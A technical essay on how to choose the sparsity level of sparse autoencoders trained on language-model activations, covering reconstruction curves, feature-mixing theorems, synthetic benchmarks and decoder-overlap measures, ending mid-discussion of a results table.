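Neuroscientists routinely hold out coordinates when they model recordings from real neurons. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021) scores models mainly on co-smoothing, which is how well they predict the activity of held-out neurons from the others. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) explains that many models accurately reconstruct the neurons they receive as input but fail to predict the rest. Recent work such as *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) still uses the score. However, *When predict can also explain* (2024) shows that models can score almost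 perfectly even when their latent variables contain structure that the true process lacks.

Nobody seems to have published this test for SAEs on language-model activations. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) masks random tokens in the text, but still gives the SAE every coordinate of the resulting activations. The test would need a new encoder, or a search method such as matching pursuit, that could work from the visible coordinates alone. The results might also be less clear than in compressed sensing. Zhang and colleagues' error rises again because the noise in each measurement is independent of the noise in the others. A network has no such noise, and the part of an activation that a sparse code misses probably has structure that spans many coordinates, so adding latents could keep improving the predictions well beyond any true count.

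### The sparsity–reconstruction curve

SAE researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0, with one point for each trained SAE. The points for one design form a falling curve, and researchers prefer the design with the lower curve. The plot is useful for comparing designs. Choosing k at the elbow, where the steep part of the curve seems to end, goes beyond that use and applies Cattell's scree test to a different curve.

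A scree plot can have a clear elbow at the wrong number of components. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* simulates a table with 20 factors whose strengths decline evenly from 5 to 0.25, then adds three much stronger factors. The scree plot then has an obvious elbow at four components, but using four gives a squared error about 25 per cent larger than using the best number.

A smooth curve can also appear to have an elbow, and its position depends on the range of k for which the researcher trained SAEs. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the part of the error that a larger dictionary cannot remove falls by about 6 per cent each time k doubles. The elbow is often defined as the point farthest from the straight line between the two ends of the curve. By this definition, it is at a k of about 77 if the plot runs from 20 to 200, and at about 400 if the plot extends to 2,000.

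Comparing designs only by their curves of sparsity against reconstruction can lead a researcher to reject the design that does best overall. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* compared several designs on eight measures, for L0 between 20 and 200. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did best on five of the eight, but slightly worse than other designs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The differences were clearest for the largest dictionaries, with about 65,000 latents.

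### A lower error with the wrong directions

Lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean that an SAE's latent directions are closer to the true features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic model, which has a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE whose latents mixed features had an error of 2.73 at k = 5, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the true features. Trained SAEs also had lower errors at other values of k below 11, including k = 1, where their latents barely resembled the features.

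Part of this gap may come from the offset b rather than from mixing. The hand-built SAE had no offset, while the trained SAE could learn one to supply the average contribution of the features it left out. By a rough calculation, the best offset would lower the error of the true directions to between 3.4 and 4. That is still well above 2.73, so mixing probably explains the rest of the gap.

A simple example with two perpendicular features shows how mixing reduces the error. The first feature is active alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both are active on 40 per cent, and neither is active on 20 per cent. The true L0 is therefore 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. Every active feature has a strength of 1. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input.

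If the latents match the features, the SAE reconstructs the first feature perfectly when it is alone. When both are active, the SAE has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Now suppose that the first latent points along 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.4 times the second, rescaled to length 1. The SAE reconstructs an input by projecting it onto this direction. When the first feature is alone, the projection misses a little, with a squared error of 0.4²/0.52 ≈ 0.308. When both features are active, the direction is close to their sum and the error is only 0.2²/0.52 ≈ 0.077. The expected loss is

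0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154

which is less than half the loss with separate features.

In this calculation the second latent still matches the second feature, which is never active alone, so the latent never fires. If the second latent pointed along the sum of the two features and the first latent along the first feature, the loss would fall to zero. Each latent would then represent a whole combination, like the "A only" and "both" latents in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example. The best solution for reconstruction is therefore even further from one latent per feature than the mixture with a loss of 0.154.

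### What the general theorem proves

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend this to any number of perpendicular features, for a TopK SAE with no biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They start from the true features and tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, so that its direction is proportional to

fᵢ + εfⱼ

When latent i fires and feature j is active but latent j doesn't make the top K, the SAE without the tilt misses feature j completely. The tilt recovers a little of feature j, which reduces the squared error by about 2ε times the product of the two strengths. On every other input, the tilt either has no effect or adds an error proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the reduction is larger than the added error. In the two-feature example, ε = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.4 to about 0.325. Training that starts from the true features would therefore move away from them.

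The theorem's only condition is met whenever inputs with more than K active features occur with non-zero probability. The true L0 is an average, and some inputs will usually have more active features than that. So although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the result as applying when K is below the true L0, the condition generally also holds when K equals the true L0 or is somewhat higher.

Suppose that the features in their five-feature model, which has a true L0 of 2, were independent and had the same distribution of strengths. The theorem would then apply as follows:

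| K | Inputs with more than K active features | Inputs where a given latent fires and another given feature is active but left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 32% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The value in the last column determines how strongly training pushes a latent away from its feature. It declines gradually, with no sudden change at K = 2, and reaches zero only at K = 5, the largest number of features that can be active at once. So for a TopK SAE, the theorem does not imply that the average is the correct K.

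The average number of active features does matter for BatchTopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used in most of their experiments. BatchTopK can give five latents to one input and none to another, so when k equals the true L0 there are nearly enough latents for every active feature in the batch. In a batch of 500 inputs from the five-feature model, chance variation would leave only about 1 per cent of the active features without a latent on average. This probably explains why their SAE learned the true features at k = 2, even though under the theorem a TopK SAE should drift away from them. The correct k may therefore depend on the SAE design as well as on the network.

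The theorem also doesn't explain the negative mixing in the paper's experiments. Strengths are positive, so the product of any two is positive, and the proof can only show that tilting latent i towards feature j lowers the error. According to a remark after the proof, the direction reverses for features that tend to avoid each other, but the proof doesn't support this. In the five-feature experiments, when two features were correlated, a BatchTopK SAE with k = 1.8 mixed them with the same sign as their correlation. It didn't mix uncorrelated features, although they still occurred together by chance.

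The offset b, which the theorem leaves out, could account for this. Suppose that b adds 0.1 of feature j to every reconstruction, and consider the inputs where latent i fires but latent j doesn't. If feature j is active with a strength of 1 on 20 per cent of these inputs, the reconstruction contains 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 too little of it on average, and a positive tilt helps. If the two features rarely occur together and feature j is active on only 5 per cent of these inputs, the reconstruction contains 0.05 too much, and a negative tilt helps. If the features are independent, the offset is already about right. The case for negative mixing therefore rests on the experiments and an argument of this kind, not on the theorem.

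### What reconstruction error can still do

If an SAE misses a third of an activation's variance, whatever the cause, its list of active latents doesn't fully describe what the network computed, and researchers should be cautious about drawing conclusions from what the list omits. A more direct check is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the network's predictions become.

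Reconstruction is better used as a minimum requirement than as a score to optimise. A researcher could discard the SAEs that lose too much of the network's behaviour and choose among the rest using other evidence, such as how well single latents match known concepts. Comparing errors at the same k is most misleading when k is too low. Once k is high enough to cover all the active features, the true directions reconstruct nearly everything, so mixing features together can reduce the error very little.

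Holding out coordinates would not remove the advantage of mixed latents when k is too low. In the two-feature example, a latent that points along the sum of both features also predicts the hidden coordinates of that sum better than either feature does alone. Researchers could instead compare SAEs with different values of k, each with its own dictionary, on synthetic activations with a little independent noise added. If the method works, the error on hidden coordinates should be lowest near the true L0. They could run this test with little compute before trying the method on a language model, where the true L0 is unknown.

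## Tests on synthetic activations with a known count

Psychologists use simulated questionnaires to measure the error caused by extracting the wrong number of factors. They choose the factors and loadings, generate answers from them, then extract too few or too many factors and compare the results with the originals. SAE researchers can run the same kind of test on synthetic activations, because they know the feature directions and the true L0 in advance.

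### Too few factors and too many

In 1996, James Wood, Douglas Tataryn and Richard Gorsuch ran simulations of this kind using principal axis factoring, a common form of factor analysis, followed by Varimax rotation. When they extracted too few factors, the loadings usually contained large errors. Extracting too many usually caused much smaller errors in the loadings of the true factors, and the main problem was some extra, meaningless factors. In a 1999 review of how psychologists use factor analysis, Leandre Fabrigar and colleagues also judged extracting too few to be the worse mistake. They still advised against extracting too many, because a researcher may build a theory around a factor that isn't there.

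The eight-item questionnaire from earlier shows where the difference comes from. Suppose its two factors correlate at 0.3 and each item loads 0.8 on its own factor. If the analyst extracts one factor, all eight items load about 0.65 on it. It correlates at 0.81 with each real factor, and the analyst would see no sign in the loadings that there are two. If the analyst instead extracts three factors from the exact population correlations, the first two account for everything the items share, so all loadings on the third are zero. In a sample, the third factor reflects chance correlations, which are small if there are enough respondents.

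These results are about m rather than k, so they don't transfer directly, but the cause of the error is similar. An SAE that can't activate enough latents for an input has to represent the missing features with the latents it does activate, much as the single factor above represents both real factors.

### Five features and fifty

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's five-feature model, which has a true L0 of 2, one feature is correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. The correlation is 0.4 in one version of the model and −0.4 in another.

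At k = 2 the SAE learned all five features, and at k = 1.8 it mixed the correlated ones. The k = 1.8 SAE started from the correct features, so the mixing had to come from the loss. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as k fell. Below k = 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also let the feature directions overlap slightly, even k = 1.8 damaged the SAE too badly to analyse, so they used 1.9.

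In this model, setting k 15 per cent too low is enough to ruin the SAE. This sensitivity may be partly due to the model's small size and to one feature being correlated with all the others.

Their 50-feature model has a true L0 of 11 and random correlations between features. (The published activation probabilities fall from 0.345 to 0.05 and add up to 9.9 rather than 11. The paper's count for the 25 most common features is off by the same ratio, so the real probabilities were probably about 11 per cent higher.) With k = 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With k = 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With k = 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

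This looks like the asymmetry that psychologists found, although the comparison slightly favours the higher setting because a k of 18 is only 1.6 times the true value, while a k of 5 is less than half of it.

### What happens when k is too high

When k is too low, training moves towards mixed latents because they give a lower reconstruction error than the correct ones. When k is too high, many other latents usually reconstruct the activations just as well as the correct ones.

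Suppose an SAE has two latents for two perpendicular features. The first latent matches the first feature, but the second points along the second feature minus half of the first. When only the second feature is active, the SAE can reconstruct the input perfectly by activating the second latent and adding back half a unit of the first. It uses two latents where the correct SAE would use one. If each feature is active independently on 20 per cent of inputs, the correct SAE has an L0 of 0.40 and the other has an L0 of 0.56. With a k of 0.56 or more, both have zero error, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. The same is true if the second latent subtracts any other fraction of the first feature.

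The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes failures at both low and high k in a model with 20 perpendicular features and a true L0 of about 5. At k = 4, the SAE mixed one widely correlated feature into all its other latents and had a squared error of 0.42. An SAE trained at k = 5 learned the correct features, but had an error of 0.53 when limited to four latents at a time. At k = 3, the latents for the ten or so most common features were completely broken. At k = 6, some latents were slightly wrong, but without the systematic mixing seen at k = 4. At k = 8, most latents were completely broken. A high k generally harmed the latents for rare features more than those for common ones.

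Setting k about 60 per cent too high therefore left many latents correct in the 50-feature model but made most of them incorrect in the 20-feature model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports an even larger effect. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature active on 5 per cent of inputs. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22, so an average of 1.1 represented features were active per input. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations, and counted a feature as matched if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

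| k | Features matched | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.0106 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.0017 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.0006 |
| 13 | 11% | 0.0003 |

Setting k to 4, more than three times the average number of active features, did no visible damage to the directions. By k = 13, the SAE had lost nearly all the features, while its reconstruction error had fallen by a factor of 34. The last two settings exceed the number of dimensions, so accurate reconstruction means little at those settings. The SAEs also had almost six latents for each represented feature, which makes many alternative dictionaries possible.

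The psychologists' advice to err on the high side therefore only partly applies here. A moderately high k is often less harmful than a low one, but there seems to be no general rule for how high k can safely be.

### Starting high, and training on two values at once

Starting with k too low also does more lasting damage than starting with it too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature model, moving k steadily to the true value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and leaving it there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at k = 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at k = 2 still had many wrong ones at the end.

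They suggest that the mixed latents learned at low k are a local minimum that training can't easily leave. This fits the difference between the two failures, since training can move an SAE away from the solutions it finds at high k once they stop reconstructing perfectly. But 5,000 steps is short, and longer training might have fixed the second SAE. When searching for k, it is better to start with a high value and lower it.

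*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* proposes a way to avoid choosing a single value. The SAE reconstructs each input twice, once with a low k and once with a high k, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. In principle, the high-k error stops training from favouring mixed features, because that reconstruction has enough latents for all of them. The low-k error rules out wasteful solutions, which need more latents than it allows. In the 20-feature model, the first settings improved on training with a low k alone but left clear mixing. After an adjustment, the SAE recovered all 20 features.

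This result is promising, but the method requires choosing two values of k and the weight between them instead of a single k. The experimenters could tell that their first attempt was inadequate only because they could compare the latents with the true features. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, they would need another way to tell whether the latents still mixed features.

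JumpReLU SAEs are an alternative, because the trainer doesn't set k directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the 50-feature model using a method from Anthropic, and L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties.

A likely reason is that the features in this model are clearly on or off. An active feature contributes a lot to the reconstruction and an inactive one contributes nothing, so a wide range of penalties separates them in the same way. If feature strengths fell smoothly towards zero, each increase in the penalty would remove a few more latents, and there would be no plateau. Bussmann and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 show no plateau between L0s of 16 and 64, where L0 roughly doubled each time they halved the penalty. But they used a different penalty, and the plateau could lie above an L0 of 64.

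### Too few dimensions and too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the 50-feature model more realistic partly by reducing the space from 100 dimensions to 40, which forces the features to overlap. They judged the SAEs by decoder overlap, an indirect measure, which was still best at roughly the true L0. The superposition here is mild, at 1.25 features per dimension, so the result is weak evidence about networks that may store hundreds per dimension.

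Second, they returned to 100 dimensions and gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features. An SAE this small reduces its error most by learning the 25 most common features, and on average 7.6 of those are active per input. The latents were cleanest at a k near 7.6, not 11. They were still imperfect there because the SAE mixed in some of the features it had no latents for.

The best k therefore depends on both the dictionary size and the network. Two SAEs trained on the same layer, one with 16,000 latents and the other with a million, should use different values of k if the layer has more than 16,000 features. The network's true L0 is at best an upper limit on the right k for an SAE too small to learn every feature.

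### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* tests this situation at a larger scale, with 16,384 features (about 21 per dimension) and a true L0 of 34. A few features are common and most are rare. Two-thirds of all features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. The trees imitate relations such as those between "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever".

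The benchmark's SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, on the assumption that the same holds for SAEs trained on language models. The paper compares five SAE designs at L0s from 15 to 45, training each SAE on 200 million activations and repeating each setting with five random seeds.

The best L0 should be below 34, by the same reasoning as in the 25-latent experiment. The least common feature has an activation probability of about 0.0005, so the 12,288 features that don't fit in the dictionary contribute at least 6 to the true L0. That leaves at most about 28 for the 4,096 most common features. This agrees well with the paper's follow-up experiments, which use an L0 of 25, a value the paper describes as a good setting for most designs.

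Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the features. A matching algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize total similarity, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. F1 measures how reliably latents fire when their matched features are active, and only then. It combines precision, the share of a latent's activations where its matched feature is active, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fires.

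A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. In an invented example, a feature is active on 10,000 tokens. At a low L0, its latent fires on 8,500 tokens, and the feature is active on 8,200 of them, which gives a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.89. At a higher L0, the latent could have the same direction but fire on 12,000 tokens, with the feature active on 9,500 of them. Recall would then rise to 0.95, but precision would fall to 0.79 and F1 to 0.86.

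### Directions and firing

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues write that the scores for directions (MCC) and for firing (F1) are best at different values of L0. They cite Chanin's 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which includes 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, with five designs at seven L0s from 15 to 45. MCC stayed high at high L0, while on most designs F1 had a clear optimum and fell beyond it. Chanin makes the slightly weaker claim that the two scores do not always peak at the same L0. All 35 SAEs had 4,096 latents and were trained on data from one synthetic model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other data.

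Even so, the finding is a problem for the idea of a single correct k. Researchers who want to steer a network with its latents care mostly about MCC, while those who use latents to detect concepts care about F1 and might need a lower L0. The conflict may be partly avoidable, because if a latent points the right way but fires too often, its threshold can be raised after training without changing its direction.

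The audit also tested sparse probing, which researchers often use to compare SAEs on language models. For probes that detected a single feature from four latents, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MCC across the SAEs, and 0.46 with F1. Chanin points out that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so latents that fire too often don't lower its score. The L0 with the best probing score may therefore give good latent directions but be too high for accurate firing. With 16 latents, probing barely distinguished the SAEs, since nearly all had accuracies above 0.99 even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

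A latent can match a feature's direction but never fire for it. In Bal's experiments, this happened for two of the 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a degraded one. One cause is that the small network stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. A score that ignores the sign matches both features to the same latent, but the latent fires for only one of them. MCC also ignores the sign, so a high MCC doesn't guarantee that the latents fire when they should.

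SynthSAEBench also varied how much a feature's strength changes from one appearance to the next, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 while the mean stayed between 4 and 5. As the variation increased, every design recovered the features' directions better (higher MCC) but detected their firing less accurately (lower F1). Features with very uneven strengths are sometimes very strong, which reveals their direction, but they are also often too weak to distinguish from interference.

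The fall in F1 is probably somewhat exaggerated. The model sets negative strengths to zero, which at a standard deviation of 10 affects about a third of a feature's appearances. The paper still counts the feature as active in these cases, although it adds nothing to the activation. With that caveat, the experiment supports the earlier concern about features that are not clearly on or off. Feature directions can be learnable even when the number of active features is hard to determine.

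### The gap to supervised probes

No SAE in SynthSAEBench came close to firing perfectly at any L0. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 that peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained on the activations with labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 of 0.974.

Linear probes detect these features accurately despite the superposition, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. The comparison favors the probes, which were trained on the correct answers and had a threshold tuned for each feature, whereas an SAE latent counts as firing whenever it is above zero. Better thresholds might close some of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the small dictionary, which makes training favor latents that mix features, whatever the L0.

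The SAEs that explained the most variance did poorly on both MCC and F1. These SAEs used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time. With the same features in fewer dimensions, they explained even more of the variance, but both scores fell. They had learned to exploit the overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations.

### The right width and L0, and still the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the mismatch between the number of latents and the number of features. They generated 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent was above 0.8.

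In the first version, every feature is active on 0.625 per cent of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200), although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

In the second version, the features' frequencies range from about three in a million inputs to 6 per cent of inputs. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

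These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the 43 per cent recovered by TopK would account for nearly 99 per cent of all the feature activity in the data, and the 7 to 9 per cent recovered by the other designs would account for 50 to 59 per cent.

The test is also hard, because even basis pursuit with the true dictionary would probably fail to find the right code on most inputs. The typical-case formula from compressed sensing gives a limit of about 14 active features for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and only about one input in ten has that few. Knowing that strengths are positive raises the limit somewhat, but not to 20. SynthSAEBench is well within its own limit.

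The features in Korznikov and colleagues' test also overlap more. A feature and its closest neighbour typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. SynthSAEBench estimates that its own level of overlap is similar to that of a billion features stored in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Language model activations may well be easier to decompose than this test in that respect, though harder in others, because the test's features have no correlations or hierarchy.

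But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because TopK found almost every direction when the frequencies were equal. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, but the other three designs failed to find them with the same dictionary size and L0. So a correct L0 is not enough on its own to recover the features, even though a wrong one damages an SAE in nearly all the synthetic tests.

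Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible but untested, and it is hard to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results. Their theorem implies that a TopK SAE drifts away from the true features whenever some inputs have more than k active, and about 44 per cent of inputs here do. By contrast, the BatchTopK SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained learned all the features in small models. Perhaps the drift is real but small. The test would miss moderate mixing, because a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has 36 per cent of its squared length in other directions and still comes close to counting as a match.

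The different scoring rules also make it hard to compare these figures with those from SynthSAEBench. Shi and colleagues warn against treating recovery percentages from different generators and matching rules as the same measure. An average similarity of 0.7, for example, could mean that every latent is a moderate match or that half are excellent matches and half are poor ones.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these SAEs at only one L0, so we don't know whether another value would have worked better. If an SAE learns only the most frequent 8 per cent of features, about 11 of those are active on an average input. An L0 of 20 then leaves about nine active latents per input that match no feature, and the 25-latent experiment suggests that a lower L0 might give cleaner latents. Training the same four designs at a range of L0s would show whether the best value for an SAE depends on which features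 it learns.

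## Signs of a wrong count in language models

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers need a way to detect a wrong L0 without them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure computed from the SAE's decoder alone, and compare it with how well the latents predict labelled concepts. In the models they tested, both measures suggest an L0 of about 200, which is higher than most published SAEs use. Other measures give values from 50 to more than 2,000.

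### Decoder overlap

In synthetic models, an SAE with the wrong k tends to mix the same features into many of its latents. Those latents then have a component in common, so their directions become more alike. Decoder overlap measures this as the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = (2 / (m(m − 1))) × Σ |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)|

Here Dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and the sum runs over every pair.

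Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify the measure with a short proof. Suppose that the true features fᵢ are perpendicular to each other and to one more feature, g. An SAE with the correct latents has an overlap of zero. Another SAE adds some of g to its latents, so that latent i points along

√(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

The cosine similarity between latents i and j is then γᵢγⱼ, because g is the only thing they share. If every γ is 0.2, the average similarity is 0.04. The formula uses absolute values because some latents may contain a negative amount of g, and positive and negative products would otherwise cancel.

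In the 50-feature toy model with a true L0 of 11, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. For the SAEs with only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, so the minimum marks the best L0 for an SAE of a given width, which can differ from the network's true L0.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three random seeds at each L0. For comparison, they ran sparse probing on more than 100 labelled classification tasks that Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues assembled in 2025. A sparse probe predicts a label, such as the topic of a text, from a few latents.

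At layer 7 of Llama, the overlap had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. At layer 5 of Gemma, it also rose sharply at low L0, but it was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0 values, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. In both models, the curve bent at an L0 of about 200, just above the values where the overlap rose sharply, and probing scores also peaked there.

In the toy models, the overlap was lowest at the true L0, so reading the answer from the bend instead is a change of rule. The change is reasonable because only a k that is too low pushes training towards mixed latents, so the overlap might rise very little when k is too high. But at Gemma's layer 5 the bend and the minimum differ, and the main reason to trust the bend is that it matches the probing scores. The overlap is therefore not fully independent evidence for 200 at that layer.

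A separate comparison used BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on a billion tokens from Gemma's layer 12. The overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, the JumpReLU SAEs had much less overlap and much better probing scores than the BatchTopK ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, whereas BatchTopK's single threshold can let some latents fire too often and others too rarely. The best L0 for a given layer seems to depend on the SAE's design, and setting it too high does less harm in some designs than in others.

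Probing can't locate the best L0 very precisely. Across the sweep at layer 12, F1 scores varied only between roughly 0.78 and 0.84. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks used the same tasks to compare four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three random seeds. With probes that used 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. Probing scores are probably good enough to show that an L0 of 10 or 2,000 is wrong, but not to choose between 150 and 250.

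An L0 of 200 is also higher than the earlier theoretical estimate of about 48 active features for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, which came from a rough argument about what a network can read out. That estimate ignored constants, so the gap isn't a contradiction. But if Gemma has more than 32,768 features, its true L0 would be even higher than 200.

### Why a low overlap proves little

Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of √(2/(π × 2304)), or about 0.017. The SAEs at Gemma's layer 12 had overlaps of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so a decoder filled with random numbers would score better than nearly all of them despite containing no information about Gemma.

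A useless dictionary can have a much lower average overlap still. Suppose that an SAE's 32,768 latents consisted of only 2,304 perpendicular directions, each repeated about 14 times. Each latent would be identical to about 13 others and perpendicular to the rest, so the average overlap would be about 0.0004. Training wouldn't normally produce such a dictionary because its reconstruction error would be too high, but a low overlap alone doesn't show that a dictionary is good.

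Averaging over all pairs also hides mixing that is weak or confined to small groups. With random background overlaps, a shared feature with γ = 0.1 in every latent would raise c_dec only from 0.0166 to about 0.0185. If each latent had a similarity of 0.3 with 20 related latents, the average would rise by only about 0.0002, because each latent is compared with 32,767 others. Most harmful mixing in a language model could plausibly be of this second kind. For example, "French poetry" might be blended into only a few related subjects.

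The proof assumes that the true features are perpendicular, or nearly so. But related concepts, such as "dog" and "wolf", may have similar directions in the network. The correct dictionary would then have some overlap, and an SAE could reduce its score by removing the shared part from each latent, which would make the latents less accurate. The toy models don't test this, because their features are either perpendicular or overlap only slightly. Comparing SAEs on the same layer helps, since the true overlap is the same for all of them, but the lowest score could still be at the wrong L0.

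*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) instead interprets the same similarities as a measure of redundancy, because two latents with similar decoder directions represent nearly the same content. Redundancy should produce a few pairs with very high similarity, while a shared feature mixed into the latents should slightly raise the similarity of many pairs. The average similarity can't distinguish these two cases, but a histogram of the similarities could.

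The measure also doesn't use the encoder, so it would miss latents like those in Bal's experiments that had the right direction but didn't fire for their features. Bal attributes this to TopK, which usually gives the available places to other latents.

Probing has the opposite weakness, since it uses only the latents' activations. Chanin randomly reassigned the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE among its latents, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Accuracy on the large set of probing tasks stayed at 0.881. The decoder overlap would not change either, because the same directions form the same pairs. An SAE could therefore score well on both measures even if its encoder and decoder were unrelated. Tests that intervene on the model do detect the damage, and the score on one of them, RAVEL, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

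Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the overlap mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low. They note that some curves have broad minima and that the match with probing is imperfect, particularly at high L0. They also tested only a few layers. They consider the measure most useful where no labelled tasks exist, as with SAEs trained on models of biology or chemistry.

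### Tuning L0 during training

Finding the bend requires training many SAEs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to adjust L0 automatically while training just one. Every 100 steps, their method checks whether the last change in L0 raised or lowered the overlap and uses the estimated slope to choose the next change. They start with a high L0, because one that falls too low can damage the SAE permanently. They also add a small bias intended to keep L0 moving down where the curve is flat. (The published formula subtracts this bias from the slope, which under ordinary gradient descent would push L0 up, so it probably has a sign error.)

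Adjusting L0 during training based on the overlap worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The overlap takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, varies from step to step and is nearly flat near the right value, so the method easily overshoots. The result also depended heavily on the starting L0, the size of the bias, the learning rate and the limits on each change, so the method largely replaces choosing k with choosing these settings.

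### Matching the length of the activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use near-perpendicular features in another way, to choose k separately for each input. If x is the activation after subtracting the offset, and the decoder directions have length 1, then

‖x‖² = Σ aᵢ² + Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all i and j that differ. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is small, and the squared length of the activation is close to the sum of the squared latent values. Their method, approximate feature activation (AFA), ranks the latents by strength and adds them until the two lengths match as closely as possible. An extra term in the loss penalises any remaining difference.

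The paper's error bound is too loose to justify this. It allows an error of up to ε(m − 1) times the sum of squares, where m is the number of latents and ε is the largest overlap between two directions. For the 12,288 latents Lee and colleagues used on GPT-2, the bound gives no upper limit on the sum of squares unless ε is below about 0.00008. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically overlap by 0.036.

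If the overlaps are random, most cancel, so the approximation's error is much smaller than the bound. For equally strong features, the typical error is then about 5 per cent, however many are active. But the approximation fails if features that are active together also point in slightly similar directions. With 50 equally strong features and an average cosine similarity of +0.02, the second sum is 0.98 times the first, so the squared length is almost double what the method assumes.

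Even when the approximation holds, the length doesn't determine the count. Two features of strength 10 and 200 features of strength 1 both give a sum of squares of 200. The count therefore depends on the strengths the encoder assigns and can be very sensitive to them. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and the latent values are 8, 5, 3 and then many 1s. The first five squares add up to 100, so the method keeps five latents. If the encoder made every value 2 per cent smaller, the method would keep nine.

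The actual results on GPT-2 varied widely with the weight on the extra loss term. The table gives the average L0 at three layers.

| Weight on the length penalty | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 2,384 | 2,419 |
| 1/32 (default) | 2,037 | 2,067 | 2,104 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 1,930 | 1,973 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 1,534 | 1,579 |

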